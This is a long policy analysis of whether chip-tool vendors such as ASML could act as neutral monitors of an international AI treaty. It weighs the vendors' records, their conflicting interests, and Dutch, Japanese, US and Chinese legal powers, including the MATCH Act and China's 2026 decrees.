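# Could ASML and other chip-tool vendors serve as neutral monitors of an AI treaty?

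## Why chip-tool vendors are considered as monitors, and what neutral would mean

A computer chip is a stack of patterned layers, often dozens, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography is the step that prints the patterns. The factory, or fab, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then projects a much reduced image of one layer's pattern onto the film, and repeats the exposure until it has covered the wafer. Other tools develop the film, etch material away and deposit more, and the wafer goes back to the lithography machine for the next layer.

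The finest pattern the machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older method. Its most advanced form, immersion DUV, uses 193-nanometre light and a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5-nanometre light, and the standard machines have an aperture of 0.33. The ratio is about 143 for immersion DUV and 41 for EUV, so a single EUV exposure prints lines roughly three and a half times finer. A fab without EUV can close part of the gap by exposing the same layer several times (multiple patterning), but this takes more machine time and spoils more chips.

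Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. It also leads in DUV, where it pushed aside Nikon and Canon of Japan over two decades of steady improvement, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, a Reuters report of July 2026. These firms also service the machines they sell, and "vendor" here covers both sales and service. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, gives sales of only 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines for 2025. With so few machines sold each year, counting them is an attractive way to estimate how many advanced chips the world can make.

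### Why an AI treaty would count machines

Most proposals for limiting AI development by treaty rely on controlling computing power. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be housed in a declared building under monitoring. The parties also have to monitor chip production, because a register of existing chips is of little use if a party can secretly make more.

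In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, while covert data centres may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will let many scattered sites work as one. They would still monitor data centres as well.

Lithography machines also limit chip output. ASML's *Strategic report* gives the throughput of its current main EUV model as 230 wafers an hour. Running nonstop, that machine would make about two million exposures a year. If a chip design needed 20 EUV exposures per wafer, one machine could finish at most about 100,000 wafers a year. Real output would be lower, because machines stop for maintenance and some wafers fail. But a party that declared far more wafers than its machines could expose, or far fewer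 than they had exposed, would need to explain the discrepancy.

### What the published proposals ask for

Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of the plants that make AI chips and of "key inputs" to those plants. Tracking would follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. Production of AI chips would stop where tracking proved impossible.

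Under the article, sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council would weigh the risk that the buyer diverts the machine or later leaves the treaty. The drafters explain in their notes that a chip stays useful for a few years, while a fab keeps producing chips for many. Their definition of the equipment covers lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and advanced packaging. They suggest starting by monitoring high-bandwidth memory, the fabrication of logic chips and the steps after it, and EUV machines as an input. They name ASML as the only maker of those machines. The monitoring methods are left to an annex that does not yet exist.

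Appendix G of *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) aims to show that inspectors could verify a national account of AI chips mostly with techniques that have close nuclear precedents, though it is explicitly not a policy suggestion. States would declare their advanced chips and the machines that make them. A state could cheat by running declared machines harder than it admits, so inspectors would put instruments on the machines or their power supply, track the fab's purchases of materials, and monitor what leaves the site. A state could also hide extra machines in a declared fab, so inspectors would search for them and compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms. A fab built entirely in secret is harder to detect. For that, Baker relies on satellites and other national intelligence, short-notice inspections of suspect sites, and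 monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs.

Baker's scheme includes toolmakers as firms to be monitored. For highly centralised suppliers, of which ASML is the clearest example, he also raises the possibility of video cameras and continuous monitoring at the perimeter.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes sending inspectors into chip fabs. If they find an EUV machine, they know roughly what kind of chip the plant can make. The number of lithography machines, or even the floor area, limits how many chips it can make. Inspectors could also take sample chips midway through production to check for any hardware features the treaty requires. The weakness, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge, is that the host state could hide manufacturing capacity from the inspectors.

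None of these provisions gives a vendor a monitoring role. Article VI and its notes treat ASML as a bottleneck, Baker's appendix has others monitor the suppliers, and Wasil and colleagues, in describing fab inspections, mention ASML only to explain what an EUV machine is. The idea of using vendors as monitors extends these proposals, and it rests on the fact that vendors already hold much of what inspectors would look for.

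### What vendors know

A vendor has records of which machines it sold and to whom, and its engineers visit the sites where the machines run. Servicing and upgrading machines brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in 2025 sales. ASML attributes part of that year's growth to customers using their machines more heavily, which would be hard to do without some view of usage. Its field engineers use machine diagnostics to plan maintenance. ASML also reports that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest type of EUV machine by the end of 2025, which is a count of activity inside other companies' fabs. Satellites can't provide that count, and an inspector who visited a few times a year would have to get it from the fab's own records.

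Baker's rough estimate that inspections would be affordable assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without interrupting production, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines. If they cannot, he warns, costs could be much higher. Vendor data is one possible way to make such checks, but it would not reveal which chip design a wafer carried unless it included the pattern, which chipmakers guard closely.

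### What "neutral" would have to mean

People who ask whether ASML could be a neutral monitor may mean any of three properties by "neutral", and a firm can have one without the others.

Independence means that no state or customer can order the monitor to act, stay silent or hand over data. It depends on who has power over the firm, regardless of what the firm wants. Vendors are subject to the law of the states where they are based, as well as some US law. They also depend on customers for access, since a fab can end the observation by turning away the vendor's engineers.

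An impartial monitor gains nothing from reporting one result instead of another, but chip-tool vendors would have a stake in what they reported. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue, some €9 billion, to come from China, according to Sterling. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council could refuse further equipment to a party it suspected of diversion, so reporting that a Chinese fab was hiding production could put that income at risk. This gives ASML a reason to keep quiet. But ASML also faces a new Chinese competitor, and accusing a fab that had begun to buy Chinese machines might hurt that competitor. American officials would worry that ASML was staying silent about violations, and Chinese officials would worry that it was making accusations to hurt a rival. Because ASML has reasons both to keep quiet and to accuse, neither side could simply correct for a known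 bias.

The same draft would give the vendors a stake in the treaty. Every transfer of covered equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The Executive Council could cap the yearly production of AI chips, which would reduce demand for new machines. Article VIII would restrict research into "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips", which fairly describes the work of ASML's research department. A vendor acting as monitor would report to the body that controlled its sales and limited its research. It would have reason to please both leading members of the Council and little reason to want the treaty to last.

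The third property is that both sides believe the monitor, since a report that convinces only the accuser does not settle a dispute. This does not follow from the other two properties. An honest firm that no government could command would still be of little use if Beijing assumed that it passed everything to Washington. Conversely, a monitor with an open stake may be believed on a particular point if the other side can check the record, or if the report costs the monitor money. The present signs are poor. Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center, a Dutch research institute, told Reuters that Chinese companies already doubt whether they can count on Dutch machines for many more years. She was talking about supply, so her remark is only indirect evidence about whether they would believe a Dutch company's reports.

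Baker lists negotiators' wish to limit partiality among the pressures that shaped nuclear verification, along with the protection of state and commercial secrets.

### The two ways a monitor can fail

A monitor can fail in two ways. It can report wrongly, by missing or hiding a violation or by accusing a party that has kept the rules. It can also leak or misuse what it learns. Even a correct report on a fab's output may reveal to a rival how productive the fab is, or show a foreign government which machines to cut off from spare parts. The host state suffers that damage even if it has fully complied with the treaty.

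More detailed treaty data makes a false report harder to sustain but a leak more harmful. Scher and colleagues try to get both detail and secrecy in their rules for AI training sites. The technical body's staff get supervised access to training data, logs record who looked at what, and inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of the building. It would be difficult to hold a vendor to a rule like that, because it has its own sales and service records before any treaty begins and needs technical data from the machines to repair them.

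Each party's fears depend on whose fab is being monitored. If the fab is Chinese, the United States has the most to lose from a withheld report, while China has the most to lose from a leak or a false alarm. Fixing one of these problems may therefore not help the party that fears another. For example, proof that a machine log is genuine would help the United States a good deal, but it would not protect China from having the log leaked to an export-control office.

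### Machines that the vendors cannot see

ASML has no service records for Nikon's scanners, so a complete picture of today's lithography would need the Japanese firms to take part. Since July 2026 there has also been a Chinese supplier. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, has begun mass production of immersion DUV machines. The plan is for about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 15% of the 131 immersion systems that ASML shipped worldwide in 2025. These reports rest on unnamed sources, and the company has published nothing about its operations.

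The Chinese DUV machines need more testing, and the source who described them to Reuters put them far behind ASML's competing models. *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts see no danger to ASML's dominance unless the United States intervenes. But even a small number of these machines could matter more to a treaty than their share of world sales suggests, because they would be outside any foreign vendor's records. The expected buyers are the leading Chinese chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which makes memory, and immersion DUV with multiple patterning can produce fairly advanced chips.

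Monitoring through vendors might also widen the gap. Van der Lugt thinks export controls have already created a business case for Chinese lithography, because buyers fear losing foreign machines or their servicing. A fab that knew its ASML machines reported to a treaty body would have one more reason to buy from Aishengna. Aishengna could be asked to report on its own machines, but Washington would then have to trust a company owned by the Chinese state, and would have the same doubts about it that Beijing would have about ASML. The alternative is to have inspectors count machines on the fab floor, as Wasil and colleagues propose, regardless of who made them.

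EUV is different for now. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine that was still years from production. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype of only the light source and promised a commercial product in three to five years. The light source performs far below what chip production requires, and the experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. If they are right, ASML's records will still cover every EUV machine in commercial production well into the 2030s.

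## What Dutch, Japanese and US law can require of a vendor

A vendor can be independent only if the states with power over it leave it free to watch and report. The legal powers that would matter most to a treaty are a state's powers to stop the vendor's engineers from visiting a fab, to compel the vendor to disclose what they saw there, and to forbid the vendor to report it to the treaty body. The Netherlands has power over ASML as its home state, and Japan over Nikon and Canon. The United States has a good deal of power over all three, because it claims jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American parts or technology, and over the vendors' American staff and subsidiaries. The MATCH Act, a bill close to passing in Congress in December 2026, would extend that power to service visits.

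### The Netherlands and the European Union

The EU controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses through its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. A company needs a licence from its national government to send anything on the regulation's common list, which includes EUV machines, out of the EU. Member states can require licences for other items for reasons of public security. The Dutch government did so in 2023 with a ministerial regulation on advanced chipmaking equipment. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a licence to export its newer immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. The government added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, in September 2024, and some measuring and inspection tools in April 2025.

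These rules license what crosses the border. For controlled machines, that includes many of the spare parts and software a service engineer needs, so the Dutch government can stop most repair visits by refusing licences. It has less power over visits where an engineer who already lives in China only reads a counter and replaces nothing. The Dual-Use Regulation does cover technical assistance, which it defines broadly enough to include testing, maintenance and advice by telephone. But the provider needs a licence only if the authorities have warned it that the equipment may be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. A treaty visit to a commercial fab would not normally meet that condition, though the Dutch government could write a national rule that covered such visits.

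Dutch authorities can require exporters to disclose a fair amount. Exporters must keep detailed records for at least five years, and the EU's dual-use regulation obliges member states to let their officials gather information on any order or transaction involving dual-use items, so officials could learn which part went into which machine in which fab. It is less clear that they could demand a wafer count from the machine's log, unless a licence condition required one.

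The Dutch intelligence services work under a separate act of 2017. It lets them ask anyone for information, and a company that agrees is exempt from confidentiality rules that would otherwise bind it. An ordinary manufacturer may refuse, because the duty to hand over stored data falls mainly on communications providers. The services may also hack into computer systems if the minister and, usually, an independent review board approve. ASML could therefore refuse a request, but it could not promise the host state that Dutch intelligence would never see its records.

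The Dutch government also has emergency powers over companies. In September 2025 the minister of economic affairs invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act to give himself power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. He suspended the order in November. The act concerns the supply of goods, so it would be an unusual way to seize service records. Still, the case gives Chinese officials a recent example of how far the Dutch government has gone in intervening in a chip company.

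No Dutch rule specifically forbids a vendor to report to an international body, but a report may need an export licence if it contains "technology". EU law defines this as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A count of wafers or running hours is unlikely to fit that definition, but a fault log that showed how to keep a machine within its specifications might. ASML would then need a licence to send the log to a treaty body based outside the EU, though probably not to one based inside it, because most such transfers within the EU need no licence.

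### Japan

Japan's controls come from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) licenses exports of listed goods and, separately, the transfer of listed technology to foreigners or to foreign countries. In July 2023 METI added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the list, covering lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. Exporters can use simplified licences for 42 friendly countries and regions, but each export to China needs its own licence. The minister said at the time that the measure was not aimed at any particular country.

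The lithography entry matters mostly to Nikon, since Canon does not sell immersion machines. Like the Dutch government, METI can block the supply of parts for a service visit. It may also have more control than the Dutch over the visit itself, because Japanese law treats technical guidance, training and consulting as ways of transferring technology. An engineer who only recorded a serial number at a Chinese fab would probably not need a licence, but one who explained how to realign a controlled machine could need one if the know-how was itself on the list.

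METI can require reports from exporters and send officials into their offices to inspect the books. Japanese intelligence agencies have traditionally depended on voluntary cooperation from companies. A 2013 act on state secrets and a 2024 act on economic security information both punish leaks of information that the government holds and has designated. They would bind Nikon if it received such information from the government, but would not make its own service records secret. Nikon could still need a technology licence before passing detailed machine data to the treaty body. Since 2022 METI has applied the same requirement to transfers to some people inside Japan who are under strong foreign influence, which might include an inspector paid by a foreign government.

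### The United States before the MATCH Act

American export controls can apply to goods that have never been in the United States. A foreign-made machine can be "subject to" the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations because of what it contains or how it was made. Under the *de minimis* rule, the regulations normally apply to exports to China if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the machine's value. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can apply to a machine with no American parts if specified American technology or software was used to produce the machine or the plant that made it.

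If a Dutch machine costs €60 million and contains €3 million of controlled American parts, its American share is 5%, which is too low to require an American licence under the ordinary content test. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department lowered the threshold to zero for certain immersion DUV machines going to advanced Chinese fabs, so any controlled American content was enough to require a licence. As a result, ASML needed American licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i before it needed Dutch ones. The American rule doesn't apply where the exporting country has an equivalent control, so when the Dutch government began to license the two models in September 2024, ASML went back to applying to the Dutch government. In December 2024 Commerce extended both the zero threshold and the foreign direct product rule to much more equipment, but it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and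 a number of other countries, an exemption it can withdraw.

Since October 2022, US law has also required "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if the goods involved contain nothing American. The rule explicitly covers servicing, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later, the Commerce Department exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries. The exemption does not cover ASML's American subsidiaries, which are themselves US persons.

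Subsidiaries also matter for compelled disclosure. American courts can order a company within their jurisdiction to produce any files in its "possession, custody or control", wherever they are stored. A parent company normally controls its subsidiary's files, but a subsidiary controls its parent's files only if it has a right to them or can get them in the ordinary course of business. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego. If engineers there use a shared database to diagnose faults in Chinese fabs, an American court would have good grounds to order Cymer to produce those records. The order would be much harder to justify if ASML kept its Chinese service data on a separate Dutch system that its American staff could not access. The CLOUD Act of 2018 could also give American authorities access to a vendor's data if the vendor rents cloud storage, as it may well do. The act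 requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they store abroad when they receive a valid warrant or order.

Companies must also keep records of transactions under the Export Administration Regulations for five years and produce them if Commerce asks. Commerce can attach reporting conditions to a licence as well.

American law could limit what a vendor reports to the treaty body. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. If a vendor showed such technology to a Chinese inspector in Geneva, the US government could count it as a transfer to China. An American court can also attach a secrecy order to a demand for data, which would bar the vendor from telling the treaty body that the US government had a copy.

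### What the MATCH Act would add

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April. Later that month, he offered replacement text in committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The two versions share a structure but differ on the points that matter most to a monitor.

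Both versions of the bill begin with diplomacy. US agencies would list the fabs that warrant controls and the equipment that China cannot yet make in volume at comparable quality. They would immediately ask "allied supplier countries", which in lithography means the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt matching controls. The introduced bill gives these countries 150 days, with one possible extension of 90 days, while the substitute gives them 240 days, with an extension of at most 60. At the deadline, the agencies must either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has complied or name those that have not.

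American jurisdiction follows for the countries they name, and the substitute lists several ways to establish it. Commerce could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machines directly, withdraw the existing exemptions for allied countries, or restrict what ASML may do with American components such as Cymer's light sources. It could also rely on General Prohibition 10, the existing rule that bars anyone from servicing an item under American export controls while knowing that someone has violated the regulations that apply to it. If a machine reached a Chinese fab without the required American licence, every later repair could be a further violation. Commerce would write to the vendors' chief executives to explain their obligations and the penalties.

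The bill would make the zero-percent threshold, so far a special rule with exemptions, the definition of an "applicable item". A machine would qualify if it contained any controlled American content, or any chip presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every modern chip fits that description, and a lithography machine contains many, so ASML could hardly escape the rule by replacing its American suppliers.

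The servicing clause affects monitoring most directly. It requires a licence for "all servicing" of any applicable item in a listed fab, and both texts define servicing as work done in person or remotely, including "testing, diagnosing" and software updates. An engineer who plugged in a laptop to read how many wafers a machine had exposed would probably be servicing it, as would a colleague who read the number from ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven. Neither text exempts treaty monitoring. Both exclude existing foreign-owned fabs in China, so a vendor could keep visiting them, but a treaty body would worry least about those fabs.

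Under the introduced bill, Commerce would have to refuse the servicing licences. The committee substitute requires a licence without stating a policy of refusal in that clause. Elsewhere in the substitute, however, agencies would have to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". The preceding sentence sets a presumption of denial for exports, so a hostile reader could conclude that servicing carries the same presumption. Refusing licences would end the vendor's presence in the listed fabs, while granting them would let visits continue on Washington's terms. Because an application has to describe the work, Commerce would also learn which machine in which fab needed attention before the treaty body did.

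As of early December, Congress looked likely to pass some version of the MATCH Act. In July, lawmakers had moved to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The defence bill is H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that Scott had not signalled support before.

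The negotiators seem to have taken the shorter deadline from one text and the softer servicing rule from the other. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days, and that ASML could service restricted tools in China only with American permission. The bill still looked harsher in October, when IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described it as barring ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China. Leaders had not released the combined package by 4 December, and the wording of the servicing clause could still determine how much a vendor would be able to see.

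### The Dutch position

The Dutch government has objected to the bill. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" in early December. A week earlier, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Both statements come from *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If Congress passes it, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Reuters and Bloomberg reports cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), published by the state-owned Global Times.

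A promise not to enforce the controls would be a weak basis for monitoring. Under the committee substitute, the commerce secretary "shall" impose them, and a later administration could penalise conduct that an earlier one had tolerated. ASML's lawyers would be unlikely to advise it to send engineers on the basis of such a promise. The White House does not seem to be offering one. A senior European official said it had answered EU complaints only by calling the bill an initiative of Congress, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

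The Dutch government accepts export controls but objects to the United States making the decisions. It describes its own controls as country-neutral. This is accurate on paper, since the 2023 regulation does not mention China and requires ASML to get a licence to ship a listed machine to any country outside the EU. But officials decide each application on its merits, and the controls have mainly affected China. The Netherlands and Japan both introduced their rules in 2023 after talks with Washington, and the two models that the Dutch government added in 2024 were the ones that the US Commerce Department had been licensing. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Dutch rules changed little except which government signs the licence.

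The Netherlands has also reportedly joined Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains among friendly countries, from minerals to chips. Japan signed at the start. Membership does not by itself give Washington a right to ASML's data, but it makes it harder to present the Netherlands as neutral between the United States and China. The approving coverage of the Dutch ministers in Chinese state media suggests that Beijing sees a difference between The Hague and Washington, or at least finds it useful to say so. That does not mean Beijing would trust a report that ASML files under Dutch law.

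### What the EU could do in reply

Since 1996, the EU has had a law against foreign extraterritorial sanctions, called the blocking statute. Its annex lists specific American laws, mostly on Cuba and Iran. EU companies may not comply with a listed law, or with court requests based on it, unless the Commission grants an exception because non-compliance would seriously damage their interests or the EU's. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on a listed law, and a company harmed by the law's application can sue for damages. The MATCH Act is not in the annex, but the Commission could add it by a delegated act, which the Council and the European Parliament can veto.

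If the act were in the annex, ASML would have a legal reason to refuse if Commerce demanded its Chinese service records under the new law. The refusal might not hold up in an American court, because the Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case about a French blocking law, that such statutes do not deprive American judges of the power to order the production of documents. If a judge ordered ASML to produce the records, it would have to break one law or the other.

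The statute would help even less with the visits themselves. It could forbid ASML to obey an American ban on servicing, but ASML would still need the light sources and other parts that Washington might withhold in response. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated the statute's annex to cover them, but large European companies still left Iran because they had more to lose in America. ASML depends on American components as well as American customers, so it is less able to defy Washington than most of those companies were.

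The countermeasures that Sjoerdsma mentioned could also include the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, which allows the EU to restrict trade, investment or public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to force a policy choice on a member state. A law that gives allies 150 days to change their export controls, or see the United States apply its own to their companies, nearly fits that description. But the instrument works by threatening economic harm, after an investigation and a vote of the member states. The threat might lead Washington to bargain over the act, and the bargain could include an exemption for treaty monitoring.

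### Whether a treaty could exempt the monitor

A standing licence exception in the US Export Administration Regulations already lets exporters send equipment without individual licences to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for use in official inspections. A similar exception for an AI treaty could cover parts, software and diagnostic work on monitored machines. The existing exception serves international organisations, though. The Commerce Department has more reason to worry that a vendor will use a spare part to win a sale, or that a vendor's repair will raise a Chinese fab's output.

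Commerce wrote those exceptions as regulations. Under the MATCH Act it might not be able to write a new one, because the statute would require a licence for "all servicing" and seems to leave no room for exceptions by regulation. Congress would then have to add the exemption, or Commerce would have to license treaty visits individually or in batches, and could stop doing so at any time. An exemption in Dutch law would not solve this problem. The committee substitute lets the United States lift its controls from an ally that has adopted matching ones, but orders it to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its own, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". If the Dutch government allowed treaty visits with little or no review, American officials could treat that as weakening.

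The three home states also give treaties different weight. In the Netherlands, a treaty provision overrides a conflicting statute if the provision is directly binding on everyone. Japanese courts and scholars generally rank treaties above ordinary laws too. In the United States, a treaty and a statute have equal rank, and the later one prevails in domestic courts. Congress could therefore pass a statute overriding a treaty's exemption for monitors. The country would then be in breach of the treaty, but the vendor would be bound by the new statute. The EU is responsible for most export control, so the Dutch government could stop applying its national control list to treaty visits, but the EU's common list would still bind ASML until the EU joined the treaty or amended the regulation.

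Legal immunity is better suited to preventing compelled disclosure. The main model is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. It makes UN archives inviolable, which means no state party may search or seize them. It also protects "experts on missions", people who work for the UN temporarily without joining its staff. They are immune from legal process for what they say and do on the mission, and their papers are inviolable. An AI treaty could give ASML engineers the same status while they worked for the treaty body.

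This protection can hold even against the expert's own country, which matters because the Netherlands is among the states most likely to pressure an ASML engineer. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in a 1989 advisory opinion on Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom a UN commission had asked to write a report on human rights. The case also shows a limit of immunity, because Romania had kept Mazilu from travelling to present his work and the opinion did not get him out of the country.

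Extending immunity to a company is harder. The conventions protect organisations, officials and individual experts, but ASML would still be an ordinary company with customers, creditors and tax inspectors. The main difficulty would be copies of the data. If an engineer's report went into the treaty body's archive but ASML kept the same machine data on its servers for maintenance, American or Dutch authorities could demand the data from ASML instead. The treaty would have to protect the data wherever it was held, and each home state would have to give up powers it now uses in tax, criminal and export cases. Governments might more easily agree to a narrower rule that let them demand the data for ordinary enforcement but not use it for export controls. China would then have to trust them to keep the two uses separate.

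The table gives the position in each home state, and under the MATCH Act as the press described it in early December 2026.

| | Netherlands and EU | Japan | United States now | United States under the MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can it stop the visit?** | Mostly, by refusing licences for parts and software. Little power over a visit that only observes. | Mostly, through parts. Technical guidance may also need a licence. | Partly. It can restrict American components and subsidiaries, but exempts much allied equipment and allied firms' American staff. | Yes, in the listed Chinese fabs. Servicing, including remote diagnosis, would need an American licence. |
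| **Can it compel disclosure?** | Yes for export records. Intelligence services can ask, and in some cases hack. | Yes for export records, by required reports and inspections. | Yes for records that American subsidiaries or cloud providers control, and for licensed transactions. | Yes, and more widely, because licence applications and conditions would cover service visits. |
| **Can it forbid the report to the treaty body?** | Only in part. Detailed technical data may need a licence if it leaves the EU. | Only in part. Listed technology needs a licence, and designated state secrets stay secret. | Only in part. Showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector counts as an export to China, and courts can order secrecy about data demands. | No express ban, but Commerce could attach conditions to each servicing licence. |

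## How Chinese law and policy treat foreign vendors' data

As the host state, China has much the same powers over a visiting vendor as the vendor's home state has. It can keep the vendor's engineers out of a fab, demand their records and forbid them to send those records abroad. Chinese statutes leave many key terms undefined, so a vendor may learn what a law covers only when an official applies it.

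### Data, secrets and espionage

The Data Security Law of 2021 covers "any information record in electronic or other form", according to the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). That includes a wafer count in a machine's log and an engineer's handwritten note. Article 36 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving "data stored within the mainland territory of the PRC" to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without approval from the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, regulators can fine an offender up to 5 million yuan (about €600,000) and revoke its business licences. ASML could easily afford the fine, but losing its licences could cost it the roughly €9 billion it expects to earn in China in 2026.

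Article 36 of the Data Security Law would apply to an American subpoena, but probably not to a request from a treaty body, which is not an institution of a foreign country. The export rule in Article 31 is broader, because it applies to any recipient abroad. Chinese ministries and regions draw up catalogues of "important data", based on how much harm a leak would do to national security or the public interest. A company that wants to send such data abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since March 2024, companies have not needed this assessment for data unless an authority has told them, or announced publicly, that it is important. ASML can therefore probably send ordinary machine logs to its headquarters in Veldhoven today, but a ministry could stop it by adding those logs to a catalogue.

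Under Article 35 of China's Data Security Law, the police and state-security organs may also obtain data to protect national security, and "relevant organizations and individuals shall cooperate". They could read an engineer's notes before the treaty body did and warn the fab that he had noticed something. A vendor in China would therefore lack independence from the host state as well as from its home state.

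The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets about the economy, science and technology as well as defence. A fab that makes chips for the military or works on a state research programme would hold such secrets, and a visiting engineer might not know which information was secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for obtaining a database on Chinese oil wells for his employer, an American information company. His defenders said officials had classified the database only after the purchase.

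The Anti-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers more than state secrets. The law firm GvW (2026) points to Article 4(3), which extends espionage to "other documents, data, materials, and items related to national security and interests". The law makes it an offence to steal, pry into or illegally provide such material for any foreign organisation, even one with no link to a spy agency. Unless Chinese law expressly allowed the work, a prosecutor could apply this provision to an engineer who counted wafers at SMIC for an international body with power over China's chip supply.

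The authorities have used these powers against foreign companies. In March 2023 they detained an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas in Beijing, and in July 2025 a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage. Also in March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients. The city's statistics bureau later imposed penalties of about $1.5 million on the firm for carrying out surveys for foreigners without approval. Counting a fab's output for a treaty body would look much like such a survey.

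### The two decrees of April 2026

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published two decrees that affect vendors. Decree 835 targets foreign laws that reach into China, much as the EU's blocking statute targets American sanctions. The Justice Ministry decides whether a foreign measure is "improper" by considering international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign state, the harm to China and "other relevant factors". The law firm Reed Smith, in *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), notes that the last factor gives officials a lot of discretion. Once the ministry has identified a measure as improper, no organisation or individual of any nationality may carry it out or help to do so.

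The decree also creates a "malicious entity list" for foreign organisations and individuals that promote such measures or take part in them, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). A full translation in the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026) shows that the authorities can freeze the Chinese assets of a company on the list, expel its staff, block its trade and forbid Chinese organisations to give it data. China, the state being monitored, could therefore end a vendor's monitoring there altogether by putting the vendor on the list.

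Obeying the MATCH Act could expose ASML to lawsuits and inspections in China. Suppose the US Commerce Department refused a licence and ASML stopped repairing a machine in Shanghai. If China's Justice Ministry had designated the American rule as improper, the fab could sue ASML in a Chinese court for its losses, and officials could inspect ASML's offices and copy its files. When members of the Dutch parliament asked what the list might mean for Dutch companies, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), declined to speculate about Chinese countermeasures but said that measures under the decree could themselves apply outside China.

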